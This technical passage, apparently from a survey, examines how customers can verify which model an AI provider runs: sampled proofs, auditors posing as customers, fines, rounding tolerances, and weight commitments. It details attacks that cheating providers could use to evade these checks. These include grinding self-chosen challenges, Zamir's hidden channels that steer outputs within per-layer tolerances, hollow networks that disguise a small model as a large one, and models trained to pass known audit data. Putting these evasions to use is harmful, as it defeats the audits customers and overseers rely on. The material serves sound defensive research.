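| 5 | 7 | 22.0% | 6.8% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 12 | 25.8% | 19.6% | 22.2% |
| 45 | 47 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each row comes from a single draw, and some chunks are bigger than others, so the exact percentages would vary. But a small sample is clearly an inefficient way to catch a single false chunk. Five samples take 22% of the proving time and have an 11% chance of catching it. If ten of the 45 chunks were false, five samples would catch at least one about 73% of the time.

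The Llama-2-70B run shows that the method can handle a large model, but only slowly. The run used a server with 2 terabytes of memory and no graphics card, and allowed at most eight tokens of context. The provider has to prepare the model only once, which took 5.4 hours. Running the integer version then took 13.5 hours, while sealing all the boundaries and proving five chunks took 21 minutes. The verifier took 46 seconds and did not need the weights.

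FlashProve, which came out six weeks later, weakened the case for proving only parts of a run. It used a graphics card, so the times aren't directly comparable, but a verifier who can get a full proof in about a minute has little reason to accept odds of 1.86%. The stronger argument for sampling now is that a provider needn't prove every request.

### Twelve requests and one draw

Most of the proving time in Lim and Yong's system is spent on the weights, so the length of the text matters little. Doubling TinyLlama's context from 8 to 16 tokens raised the time from 94.8 to 99 seconds. A provider can therefore prove several requests together by placing them side by side in one run, with a rule that stops each from using the others' text. Twelve requests took 182 seconds this way, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds for twelve separate proofs.

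The saving comes with a lower chance of catching a provider that falsifies the same chunk in all twelve requests, because the requests share one random draw. If the verifier samples two of TinyLlama's 45 middle chunks, twelve separate audits would have a 42% chance of catching the falsification at least once. The combined audit has a 4.4% chance, the same as for a single request. Calculations of how often a provider risks detection should therefore count draws rather than answers.

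### Trying again until the sample misses

All these odds assume that the provider can't predict the draw, but it can if the challenge is a hash of its own record, as in the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. The provider seals a false record, computes which chunks the hash selects and, if any are false, changes the record slightly and tries again. Cryptographers call this grinding. It is hopeless against a full proof, where each attempt has a tiny chance of success, but a spot check often misses the false chunks on the first attempt.

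Lim and Yong tested the attack on GPT-2. They falsified one boundary, which made two of the 25 middle chunks false. Each new attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop because they only had to replace that boundary and its commitment, without rerunning the model. With ten samples, an unpredictable draw would catch the forgery 65% of the time. A grinding provider escaped after three attempts on average, and the longest of 200 trials took 16 attempts, or a fifth of a second.

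A larger sample doesn't solve the problem. If only one of the 25 chunks was false and the verifier checked 24 of them, the provider would still escape detection after an average of 25 attempts, which would take about a third of a second at the same speed. With the sample used for Llama-2-70B, the provider would need an average of 1.02 attempts.

The remedy is to fix the record first and then take the random value from another source. An auditor can send a fresh random number after receiving the commitments, or the two sides can use a public beacon, which publishes random values at regular intervals. The design by Xia and colleagues uses a beacon called drand. The auditor acknowledges the sealed record, waits for the next drand value, and hashes it together with the record's last hash to decide which steps to check.

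Who draws the sample matters if someone other than the auditor has to trust the result. An auditor who picks a random number knows that the provider couldn't have predicted it, but an outsider can't rule out that the two agreed on it beforehand. With a public randomness beacon, anyone can repeat the draw, although they have to trust that enough of the beacon's operators are honest.

An outside random value prevents grinding only if the service that registers the records follows strict rules:

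- It accepts one record per request. Otherwise a provider could register a thousand records before the beacon publishes its value, then use one that the draw happens to spare.
- It decides in advance which beacon value will count, so that the provider can't choose among old ones.
- It ties every retry to the original request, because a new session number would otherwise give the provider another draw.
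- It keeps evidence that it accepted the record before anyone knew the random value. A timestamp on the beacon's value alone doesn't show this.

A tamper-evident log with independent witnesses could provide much of this, but it would need an extra rule against two records for the same request. Lim and Yong's software can accept an outside random value, but they leave the registration service to whoever deploys it. They measured overhead only with challenges computed from the provider's own record. Xia and colleagues' main prototype generates its random numbers locally after sealing, and doesn't use drand either.

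### Auditors who pose as customers

*IMMACULATE* samples whole requests instead of parts of a single request. The auditor sends prompts that look like any customer's, and the provider returns a commitment to its logits with every reply. After receiving a reply, the auditor identifies itself and demands a proof. By then, the provider has already committed to the logits it claims to have used, and it is too late to send the request to a better model.

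To produce the proof, the provider reruns the reference model at higher precision. The rerun follows the tokens in the actual reply, so a small rounding difference can't make it produce different text. At each token, the program compares the recorded probabilities with the new ones. One measure of the distance between them is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the record gives three tokens probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and the rerun gives 60%, 30% and 10%, the distance is (7 + 6 + 1)/2 = 7 percentage points, or 0.07. The auditor sees the distribution of these distances, but not the model's weights.

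Large distances are rare in honest runs. For Llama-3-70B at 16-bit precision, 0.017% of the distances were above 0.1. The share rose to 1.7% at 8-bit precision and to 11% when Llama-3-8B generated the replies. The auditor flags a request if too many of its tokens have large distances.

With limits chosen to avoid false alarms, the test flagged 42% to 99% of replies from a smaller model, depending on the model and the type of question. It flagged only 1.3% to 10.3% of replies from an 8-bit model. The estimated rate of false alarms was below one in 100,000, but this was extrapolated from only a few thousand requests.

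A test that detects only 1% of cheating can be enough if the auditor sends many requests. Suppose the provider cheats on one request in ten and the test flags 1% of those. Each audit then has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the provider, and about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of at least one flag. The number of audits needed is the same whether the service handles a million requests a day or a billion.

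Honest replies might occasionally raise a flag, so the suggested rule is to reject a provider only if at least four of a day's 3,000 audits are flagged. A provider cheating at this rate would fail on at least 30% of days, so its chance of going a month without being rejected would be less than one in 10,000.

Recording and committing to the logits reduced throughput by 0.3% to 1%. The proofs take much more computation. The prototype computes them on ordinary processors in a trusted execution environment, and each takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original run did on graphics cards. For a service with a billion requests a day, 3,000 proofs would add less than 0.3% to the total running time. For a service with only a million, the same 3,000 proofs would take longer than all the day's inference. The prototype doesn't need special graphics cards, but it still depends on trusted hardware.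 A cryptographic proof could remove that dependence but would take more computation.

The same check can expose overbilling. Some providers charge for reasoning tokens that the customer never sees, and could inflate the count. The proof recomputes the count along with the reply. *IMMACULATE* argues that inflating the count amounts to running a different model, but its experiments didn't test this separately.

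The guarantee depends on the auditor remaining unrecognised until the reply arrives, so its accounts, payments and prompts all have to look normal. The guarantee also assumes that the provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. At 1%, the auditor would need about 30,000 requests for the same confidence. Like a test from outside, the audit assesses the service as a whole. A customer who wanted to check one reply would have to request a proof of it before the provider deleted the logits.

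### Sampling inputs and layers together

In *PrivaDE*, the protocol for valuing data before buying it, the verifier picks some of the inputs at random, and then some of the model's layers for each of them. The company that ran the model proves in zero knowledge that it computed those layers correctly.

For example, a company might run a ten-layer model on 100 inputs and falsify one layer for ten of them. The verifier picks 25 inputs at random and checks six random layers for each. On average, the sample includes 2.5 of the ten inputs with a falsified layer, and each of those has a 60% chance of being exposed. The verifier has a more than 80% chance of catching the company after checking only 150 of the 1,000 layer computations. If the company had falsified a layer for only one input, the chance would be 0.25 × 0.6 = 15%, the same as the share of the work checked.

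The design tolerates this weakness because the value estimate is an average over all the inputs, so changing one has little effect. This reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot reply, where one changed word can reverse the meaning.

In tests on small image classifiers, checking 20% to 30% of one section of the network took between about 2 seconds and 13 minutes. The slowest case was a model with only 1.7 million weights.

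### Making cheating unprofitable

A low chance of being caught may be enough to deter cheating if a provider that fails a check is fined. Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2008), in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation*, calculated how large the fine has to be. They were thinking of projects such as SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search radio data for signs of alien life. Someone had released a modified version of its program that sent back made-up results without doing any computation.

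Suppose a contractor earns a reward r for each job and pays a fine f instead if a check shows that the result is false. If checks catch a false result with probability p, a contractor that cheats earns on average

r(1 − p) − fp

before its own costs. This is zero or less when f/r is at least (1 − p)/p. At the odds of 3 in 161, the fine has to be about 53 times the reward.

Lim and Yong compare the penalty with the gain from cheating, as Yao and colleagues do for disputed answers, but separate the chance of an audit from the chance that it finds the problem:

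a · p · F > g

Here g is the gain from cheating on one answer, a is the probability of an audit, p is the probability that the audit finds the problem, and F is the penalty. Suppose cheating saves one cent per answer and an audit has a 3 in 161 chance of finding the problem. If auditors check every answer, the penalty has to be above 53.7 cents. If they check one answer in ten, it has to be above $5.37. Both are small sums for a company, so even a weak check could deter a provider that only wants to save on computing, provided it has the money available and someone can collect it.

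Hashing the intermediate results lets a much smaller fine deter guessing. Suppose the boss of such a project rechecks 2% of jobs, and a contractor can guess the right answer 99% of the time. A contractor that guesses is then fined only once in 5,000 jobs, so the fine would have to be about 5,000 times the reward. Belenkiy and colleagues therefore require a hash of all the intermediate results along with the answer. A contractor that skips the work can't produce the right hash even if its guess is correct, so a fine of 50 times the reward is enough.

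A deposit may not deter cheating if the same money has to cover many answers. In *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) study networks that take a percentage of the provider's deposit each time they catch it cheating. Suppose the deposit is 1,000 units, an audit catches 1% of false answers, and the penalty is 20% of the deposit. The average penalty for a false answer is then 2 units, which is just enough to deter a provider that would save 2 units by cheating. Once the provider has paid one penalty, its deposit is 800 units and the average penalty falls to 1.6. Cheating still saves 2 units, so it becomes profitable.

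The extra deposit needed to prevent this depends on how long the provider expects to stay. With the same audit rate and penalty, a deposit 3.8% larger is enough if the provider has a 5% chance of leaving in each round, but the deposit has to be about three times as large if that chance is 0.1%. Shang and colleagues estimate that a provider could increase its profit by 1.5% to 8% in this way on three existing designs, including *EigenAI*. That estimate assumes deposits that only just meet the simpler condition, so a network that requires a larger deposit might not have the problem.

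Taking the whole deposit after one failure also removes the incentive to cheat, but a single false alarm would then ruin an honest provider. Shang and colleagues instead propose more frequent audits and larger penalties for providers with suspicious records. They would also keep part of the deposit at risk for a while after a provider leaves, so that the provider can't cheat heavily just before withdrawing its money. In simulations that deliberately started with weak penalties, their proposal reduced the profit from cheating by 31% to 54%.

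### Where penalties fail

A fine large enough to deter cheating on ordinary answers may be far too small for an important one. Suppose a provider could earn $1 million by falsely reporting that a program has no security flaws. If an audit had a 3 in 161 chance of catching the lie, the fine would have to exceed $53.7 million to deter it, even if an audit were certain. A later fine might also do little to help a customer who had already acted on the report. The verifier should therefore ask for a proof of every chunk of such an answer. Lim and Yong's protocol allows this using the boundaries already sealed, as long as the provider still has the trace.

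Fines also have little effect on a provider that isn't trying to make money. Belenkiy and colleagues consider contractors that only want to do damage but have to earn enough to pay their fines. At the minimum fine, such a contractor could falsify every job and still break even, apart from its computing costs. A fine about five times as large would limit it to falsifying roughly one job in five. An intruder who takes over an honest provider's server doesn't pay the fine.

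The provider might also refuse to open the record. Suppose a failed check costs it 54 cents and a refusal costs nothing. Even if the sampling worked as designed, the provider could cheat on every answer and never pay, by supplying proofs when the draw missed the false chunk and refusing when the draw hit it.

The penalty for refusing therefore has to be at least as large as the penalty for failing a check. Xia and colleagues count a missing opening as grounds for rejection, and *PrivaDE* proposes taking a deposit from a party that abandons the protocol. An honest provider that loses a trace to a disk failure would face the same penalty as a cheat, so the rules need to give providers enough time to respond and state how long they have to keep their records. Verifiers also need a reason not to demand proofs endlessly, so *PrivaDE* suggests charging them for each one.

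## Whether small rounding errors can be tolerated layer by layer

Two correct runs of the same model on ordinary chips may round numbers differently, so an honest record can be slightly off. Sampling odds and fines don't account for this, because they are calculated as if each part of a record were either true or false. A verifier that repeats one layer usually has to accept any output within some tolerance of the one it computed. That is safe only if a long series of nearly correct steps always leads to a nearly correct answer.

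### Why honest runs differ

The order in which numbers are added can change the result, as the sum of 100, 0.4 and 0.4 showed. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bf16, where the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 gives 1.0078 if the chip adds the two small numbers first, and 1 if it adds 0.0016 and 1 first.

A graphics card splits a long sum among many small processors and then combines the partial results in a repeatable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got identical bits every time. But the order can change with the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. The kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on the card) split a sum one way for a few requests and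 another way for many. A customer's activations can therefore depend on how busy the server is, but not on the content of the other requests. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, never found that changing the text of the other requests in a batch affected a request.

Rounding also depends on hardware and software versions. An A100 adds eight products at a time in circuits that software can't rearrange, and other chips may group them differently. Splitting a layer across more GPUs can also change the order of addition, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025).

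In the 32-bit measurements used to set TAO's limits, Yao and colleagues found that results from different graphics cards typically differed by 0.000001 to 0.00001 at a single step, and that the differences did not grow steadily from the first layers to the last. The differences can be much larger with 16-bit numbers and older software. Cankaya ran Qwen2.5-7B with two versions of Nvidia's software, CUDA 11.8 and 12.1, and the activations differed by 1% to 5%.

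Even a tiny difference can change the text if two tokens are almost tied. Thinking Machines Lab asked a model with 235 billion weights about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at his birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in eight. Yuan and colleagues tested a small reasoning model on a mathematics competition with 12 combinations of card type, number of cards and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy was about nine percentage points in bf16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

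### What identical runs cost

Thinking Machines Lab removed the effect of batch size with kernels that always add numbers in the same order, after which all 1,000 answers about Feynman matched. The standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B, while the first deterministic version took 55 seconds and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the loss of throughput at about 61.5%, but that figure is the increase in time, which corresponds to a 38% fall in throughput.

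Later designs try to avoid slow kernels. *CoRun* (2026) uses padding to keep the batch shape fixed, so that standard kernels can run most of the computation. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens quickly, checks them using a fixed order of addition, and rolls back if the results differ, so the overhead depends on how many requests need identical results. Cankaya reports that DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the deterministic kernels in its V4 model.

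A server with deterministic kernels can still produce different results if its other parts vary. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the scheduler and the cache control which tokens and earlier results reach the kernels, so they must be deterministic too. Results can also differ between types of chip. *BlockLock* (2026) guarantees identical results only within one deployment, and counts each type of card as a separate deployment. The ReproFuse kernels in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), however, gave identical results for linear layers on three generations of Nvidia cards.

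Cankaya's own approach doesn't change the provider's kernels. The provider records the type of card, the exact weights, the software versions, how it split the model across cards, and the batch size at each step. A verifier with this information can repeat the additions in the same order. The verifier doesn't need the same card, because Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia cards on an ordinary processor. In a test on one attention block of Qwen3-4B, all 71 million numbers matched. The method fails if a kernel adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, as one kernel for quantized models did.

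### Zamir's theorem

A provider that uses ordinary kernels and doesn't record these details needs a tolerance for rounding errors. Zamir proved in *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (February 2026) that applying a tolerance at each layer can let the provider choose the answer almost freely.

The theorem concerns networks with k layers. Each layer multiplies the previous activations by its weights, and every layer except the last then applies the function φ, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The verifier receives a record of every layer's activations. It recomputes each layer from the *recorded* activations of the layer before and accepts the record if every recorded number is within δ of the recomputed one.

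Take any such network F, with weights no larger than g (where g is above 1) and outputs between −R and R. For any tolerance δ above zero, there is another network F′ with the same number of layers and two properties:

1. If nobody introduces errors, F′ gives exactly the same output as F for every input.
2. For every input and every target output between −R and R, there is a record that passes all the checks and ends in that target.

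To build F′, Zamir adds two channels to each hidden layer for every output, where a channel is one extra activation per layer:

1. The first layer sets both channels to zero.
2. Each later hidden layer multiplies them by g. In an honest run they stay at zero.
3. The last layer multiplies the first channel by a weight M and adds it to the output. It multiplies the second by M and subtracts it. Two channels are necessary because φ doesn't let a negative number through.

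The weight is

M = 2R / (δ · g^(k−2))

A cheating provider puts a small number u into one of the channels at the first layer and computes everything afterwards correctly. The number grows by a factor of g in each of the k − 2 remaining hidden layers, so the output changes by u · g^(k−2) · M, which equals u · 2R/δ. The provider never needs to change an output by more than 2R, the full width of the output range, so u never has to exceed δ.

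Zamir's example uses R = 20, a typical range for logits, with δ = 0.001, g = 2 and k = 20. Then δ × 2^18 is 262.144, and M is 40/262.144, or about 0.15, an ordinary size for a weight. Suppose a token's honest score is 12 and the provider wants 15. The provider writes 0.000075 into the first channel. After 18 doublings this is about 19.7, and multiplying by M adds 3 to the score.

A larger sample wouldn't help, because even a verifier that checked every neuron would find only one discrepancy, about one-thirteenth of the tolerance. Tightening the tolerance wouldn't help much either. If δ were 100 times smaller, seven more layers would offset the change, and M would be about 0.12.

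### Who built the network

The attack requires F′ to be the committed network, so the provider, or someone working with it, must have built the weights. Zamir argues that verifiers should expect this when a company commits to its own model. Audits are mostly benchmark tests, and F′ passes any test that F passes because it computes the same function. An inspector who could read the weights might notice channels that are always zero, but a company with secret weights wouldn't allow this.

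*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already shown that someone who can alter a network's weights or architecture can exploit rounding errors to make a tool that certifies the network's behaviour give a wrong result.

The proof doesn't cover transformers, which also contain attention and steps that rescale the activations, so an attacker would have to adapt the construction. Steering every output of a language model would require two channels for each token in the vocabulary. But an attacker might only want to promote one chosen token, which would need just one channel.

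The theorem also leaves open whether a provider can steer a model whose published weights nobody designed for the purpose. The best evidence comes from Yao and colleagues, who attacked three published models. No attack succeeded under TAO's published limits. Under looser limits, which allow for the largest rounding error that could occur, the attacks succeeded 15% to 59% of the time on BERT-large, depending on how far behind the target started, and 6% to 13% of the time on Qwen3-8B.

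No attack succeeded under the published limits, but the tests offer limited reassurance. For Qwen3-8B, Yao and colleagues chose target tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, and even the closest group started roughly 18 points behind the top logit. The failed attacks on that group narrowed the gap by about 2 points on average. A token with a probability of 80% is only 2 points ahead of one with 11%. If an attacker could move a plausible runner-up as far as these random tokens, it could often choose between two sensible words, which might reverse the meaning of a sentence.

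### Removing the tolerance

With a tolerance of zero, each layer has only one acceptable result, so if every layer is correct, the final answer is too. This is why most proof systems use integers. Integer addition doesn't round, so the order of addition doesn't affect the total as long as the total fits in the available bits. Chen (2026) calculates in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* that with eight-bit weights and activations, a 32-bit total can't overflow for any neuron with up to 132,104 inputs.

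Eight-bit models on ordinary servers get only part of this benefit, because the server converts the integer totals back to floating point by multiplying them by two scale factors. Chen put faults into this step in Qwen3-1.7B. Four of the five types of fault passed every check in every test, because they moved a result by no more than one step of the bf16 format. Two honest kernels can differ by that much, so a tolerance that accepts honest kernels also accepts these faults.

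Chen's remedy is to use only powers of two as scale factors. Multiplying by a power of two changes a number's exponent but normally doesn't round it. With models quantized this way, two standard kernels that had agreed at only 8 of 196 layers agreed at all 196. They also produced identical text for all eight test prompts at each of three model sizes. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, changed by −0.28% to +0.48%.

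Even a proof system based on integers can contain a tolerance. Lim and Yong acknowledge that their checks on activation rescaling accept a range of values, and that they haven't proved that every value in the range leads to the same tokens. Wang's theorem for NANOZK avoids this problem only by assuming that each layer's proof encodes the transformer's arithmetic faithfully.

### Bounding the error in the final answer

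Another remedy is to keep the tolerance but apply it to the whole run. TOPLOC does this by having its verifier start from the text and compute every layer itself. In Zamir's example, the verifier's extra channel would still be at zero after the last hidden layer, while the provider's would be at 19.7, a difference too large for any reasonable tolerance.

A verifier could also calculate how much an error at each layer might change the output. For F′, the verifier would find that an error of 0.001 in the first layer can change the output by 40. Yao and colleagues consider such calculations impractical for deep networks. The worst-case bounds are already very loose for single operators, and carrying them through dozens of layers would make them even looser.

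*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) builds the tolerance into the proof instead. Its protocol follows the same rounds as exact sumcheck, but the verifier accepts two values as equal if they differ by at most δ. A cheating prover may therefore succeed if its error shrinks to δ or less over the rounds. In the earlier example, the prover claimed 40 instead of 39 and sent 35 + 15t + t² in place of 35 + 12t + t². Its claim was off by 3 at the start of that round and by 3t at the end. Reducing the error doesn't help the prover in exact sumcheck, where only an error of zero passes. With a tolerance, a random t of 0.1 would reduce the error to 0.3, and the next round might reduce it further.

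Bitan and colleagues therefore track how much the error could shrink over all the rounds together. If the prover's original claim is off by more than Δ, it passes with probability at most about

v·d/|S| + 2^v · ((v + 1) · δ/Δ)^(1/c)

Here v is the number of rounds, d is the degree of the polynomial in each variable, |S| is the number of values the verifier can randomly choose from, and c is about 2d when the protocol uses complex numbers. The first term also appears in exact sumcheck. The second term is the chance that the error shrinks to within the tolerance, and it decreases as δ gets smaller relative to Δ.

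The guarantee needs more precision than standard floating-point numbers have. Checking a sum of about a billion products with at least a 50% chance of catching a false claim requires Δ to be 2^111 times δ, which takes about 111 extra bits of precision. Reducing a cheat's chance of escaping detection to one in a billion takes 227 bits. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 bits of precision, and a 64-bit one has 53.

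Bitan and colleagues left computations with many layers as an open problem. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, solved it in November for circuits made of additions and multiplications. They set the tolerances by working backwards from the final check on the input, so that a large error in the output can't shrink below the limit before it reaches that check. Zamir's example shows why using the same tolerance for every layer won't work. An error in the first layer's extra channels grows 40,000-fold, so keeping the output accurate to 0.01 would require a tolerance of 0.00000025 in that layer.

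The number of extra bits in the protocol grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and the verifier needs public limits on the size of the intermediate values. The result is theoretical, and applying it to a neural network would also require expressing φ and the exponentials in attention as additions and multiplications. But it shows that a sound proof is compatible with approximate arithmetic, which Zamir's theorem might seem to rule out.

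### Which schemes are exposed

A scheme is vulnerable if the verifier starts a check from activations the provider recorded and accepts a slightly inaccurate result, because the next step then treats the error as correct input.

| Scheme | What the verifier starts from | Can tolerated errors build up? |
|---|---|---|
| Path test (Anchuri and colleagues) | Recorded activations | Yes, if it allows for rounding |
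| Layer checks (Baser and colleagues) | Recorded activations | Yes |
| TAO (Yao and colleagues) | Recorded inputs to one operator | Yes |
| CommitLLM | Recorded activations | Yes, starting from attention |
| VeriLLM | Recorded inputs to a segment | Yes, from one segment to the next |
| Sampled proofs (Lim and Yong) | Committed activations | Unknown, because of the rescaling steps |
| TOPLOC, DiFR and *IMMACULATE* | The text | No |

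Verde, *EigenAI* and FlashProve aren't in the table because they require exact agreement.

For most of the exposed schemes, the danger depends on where the weights came from. A customer checking a reseller's copy of a Meta model doesn't face Zamir's attack unless Meta built the weights to enable it. The path test is more exposed because it is also meant for companies that keep their weights secret, and such a company could commit to its own F′.

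In TAO, a challenger could be right and still lose a dispute. Suppose the model's owner is also the provider and uses Zamir's construction. The challenger reruns the model, gets a very different answer and opens a dispute. The search leads to an operator whose recorded output is far from the challenger's. But the final check recomputes that operator from the provider's recorded inputs, and the recorded output is correct for those inputs. The only error is a tiny one in the first layer, within the published limit, so the committee would have to side with the provider.

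## What a commitment to the weights says about the model

Exact arithmetic removes the tolerance that Zamir's attack exploits, but the provider still chooses the network. Even a perfect proof shows only that the provider has some set of weights that matches the commitment and produces the answer from the prompt. If those weights are secret, the customer sees only the commitment to them, a short string of bytes that doesn't reveal how large, accurate or safe the model is.

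### A large model with a small one inside

In a typical proof system for secret models, the provider publishes the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers) and a commitment to the weights. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) shows how a provider can exploit this arrangement to sell a large model while running a small one.

The provider builds a large network that gives exactly the same answers as a small one, commits to the large network, and serves customers with the small one. When someone demands a proof, the provider truthfully proves that the large network gives the answer the customer received. It doesn't have to forge a proof or switch models after committing.

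A provider can enlarge a network by adding blocks that don't change the numbers passing through them. A transformer block computes an adjustment and adds it to the numbers it receives. If it receives 2 and 5 and the adjustment is 0.5 and −1, it outputs 2.5 and 4. If all its weights are zero, the adjustment is zero too, and it outputs 2 and 5. The provider can put any number of these zero-weight blocks after the real ones. Each has the declared size and shape, and the proof system treats its zeros like any other weights.

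The provider can also make every layer wider by carrying several copies of the small network's activations. If those activations are 1 and 3, a wide network with two copies carries 1, 3, 1 and 3. Transformers regularly rescale their activations by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Both lists have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the small network's activations become −1 and 1, and the wide network's become −1, 1, −1 and 1. The copies still match, and the provider sets the weights so that the copies never mix. If the small network's last layer has weights 4 and 2 for some token, that token's score is 4 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = −2. The wide network applies half of each weight to both copies, so its score is also −2 + 1 − 2 + 1 = −2.

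Widening fails in networks that mark each token's position with fixed sine waves, because the verifier computes those values for the declared width and they don't come in matching copies. Many newer models mark positions differently. Adding empty blocks works regardless of how positions are marked.

The provider can prove an answer without running the large network, because it can write out that network's trace by copying the small network's activations and filling in zeros.

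### What the provider saves

Gong and colleagues disguised a network with 6 layers of width 512 as one with 12 layers of width 1,024. Doubling the depth doubles the number of weights in the blocks and doubling the width quadruples it, so the declared network had about eight times as many. They compared it with a genuine network of the declared size, using the proof method from zkGPT. The times in this table are multiples of those for the small network:

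| Network | Reading the prompt | Generating the reply | Proving | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, declared as small | 1 | 1 | 1 | 45.6 KB |
| Small, declared as large | 1 | 1 | 4.81 | 88.3 KB |
| Genuinely large | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.74 | 88.3 KB |

The provider spends 58% less time than an honest one reading prompts and 68% less generating replies. These networks were tiny and ran on a desktop processor, so the percentages could be quite different for a commercial model.

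Proving takes as long as it would for a network that really is large, so the attack saves much computation only if the provider rarely has to produce proofs. With FlashProve, proving takes at least 70 times as much GPU time as running the model. If a provider had to prove every answer at that ratio, the attack would save about 1% of its total computation. If it had to prove only one answer in 10,000, it would keep nearly all of the saving.

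The symposium's reviewers accepted the paper but doubted that providers have a motive to disguise a small network as a larger one. Customers mostly judge a model by its answers, and the disguised network's answers are exactly as good as the small one's. If a provider exaggerates the size wildly, poor answers may expose it, and exaggerating slightly saves little money. Gong and colleagues reply that companies advertise the size of their models, that many pricing schemes depend on size, and that small savings add up over many requests.

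The reviewers' doubt seems fair for an ordinary chatbot. The attack matters more to someone who cares about the computation itself, such as a network that pays its members according to the size of the model they run. Some people in that market already misread these proofs. Gong and colleagues quote a glossary by Ledger, a cryptocurrency wallet maker, that describes a proof of inference as "confirming that a certain computation has been done".

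### Looking for empty layers

The attack works only if the weights are secret, because anyone who downloads an open model can see whether half its blocks contain only zeros and can check that the provider committed to the developer's weights. Lim and Yong add that even with open weights, a proof that the answer is correct does not establish a minimum amount of computation used to produce it.

If the weights are secret, the provider could prove in zero knowledge that none of its matrices is all zeros. This would require extra proofs for every matrix, and a provider could get around it with nonzero weights that have no effect, such as those of two neurons that always cancel each other out. To rule out every such trick, the provider would have to prove that the weights can't be reduced to a network that needs less computation, which Gong and colleagues expect to be difficult in general.

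Auditors could instead test the model's behaviour by sending unusually hard prompts, or by having the provider switch off parts of the network and checking whether the answers change. If a block is empty, switching it off won't change the answers. These tests make cheating riskier but don't guarantee that an auditor will detect it.

Attested hardware deals with the problem more directly. If the measured software multiplies every matrix in full, zeros included, the provider saves no computation. But the customer then has to trust the chip maker, which a proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

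### Tying the weights to a name

Someone also has to establish that the committed weights are the ones the company advertises. Customers can check this themselves for an open model, but for a secret one they depend on the developer's statement that the root belongs to the advertised product.

That statement would help against dishonest resellers. Zhang and colleagues use the term "model provenance integrity" to mean that an endpoint sold under a model's name leads to that model. If OpenAI published a root for GPT-5, customers could demand proofs that match it, and a reseller could get those only from OpenAI or another company with the weights. The root wouldn't protect customers from OpenAI itself, which could publish the root of any model.

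Lim and Yong separate the registrar, which ties a model's name to a commitment, from the company that runs the model. If one company does both, an outsider has to check the model's identity. They also point out that a hash of the weights isn't enough to identify a model. With a different tokenizer, for example, the same weights would receive different numbers for the same prompt. Their list of what a registry should fix includes the tokenizer, the rule for choosing tokens, the software version and the settings that convert the model to integers. Their software hashes only the main weight matrices and the scale factors for the activations, so the registry would have to cover the rest.

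The instructions given to a model can matter as much as its weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a public reference file for funding agencies that use a model to score applications. The file identifies the approved model, the scoring rubric and the prompt. An applicant who disputes a score can check a hardware attestation against the file to confirm that the agency loaded all three.

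European documentation rules require much less. The *Model Documentation Form*, available from IBF Solutions, accompanies the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, "where available". Its examples are a secure hash if the provider distributes the model's files, and a web address if it sells a service. A web address doesn't identify the weights the service uses, and the provider can change them at any time. The code's documentation commitments appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*.

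### Passing an audit and failing in use

A commitment prevents a provider from showing one model to the auditor and another to the public, as long as both receive proofs tied to the same root. It can also prevent a company from using different models for different customers, which *FairProof* (2024) calls model swapping. In *FairProof*, the company commits publicly to its weights, then gives each customer a proof that the committed model made the decision and a certificate of how fairly the model treats cases like theirs.

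But a provider that knows the test in advance can build a model that passes it and behaves badly on other data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built such models in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. Without any false proofs or switching of models, the models scored over 99% on an auditor's data and below 30% on new data of the same kind.

The main example is an insurance company that saves money by refusing claims. An auditor shows it a set of test claims and asks for a proof that its secret model decides at least 95% of them correctly. The company prepares training data containing every test claim with the right answer, surrounded by almost identical claims marked "refuse". If a test claim for $1,200 deserves approval, the data might also include refused claims for $1,199 and $1,201. The company then uses this data to train a decision tree, which reaches its answer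 through a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree memorises the test claims and refuses nearly everything else.

A proof that the company trained the tree correctly wouldn't expose the trick, because the company rigged only the data. Comparing the training data with the test data doesn't reliably expose it either. Luck and colleagues added more copies of the test claims to the training data until the two sets passed a standard statistical test for similarity.

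The same method defeats fairness audits. A common measure of fairness is the gap between the shares of men and women who receive a favourable decision. On three datasets, the rigged models had a gap near zero in the audit and near 100 percentage points in use. Luck and colleagues found six of nine published schemes for certifying secret models at least partly vulnerable, often because the schemes allow public test data or don't state when the provider first sees the test data. They ran most of their experiments on decision trees and only preliminary ones on neural networks, so the effect on a large language model could be smaller. But a developer that trains a language model on a benchmark's questions gains the same kind of advantage.

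The remedy is to change the order of the audit, much as an outside random value prevents grinding:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws fresh test cases at random.
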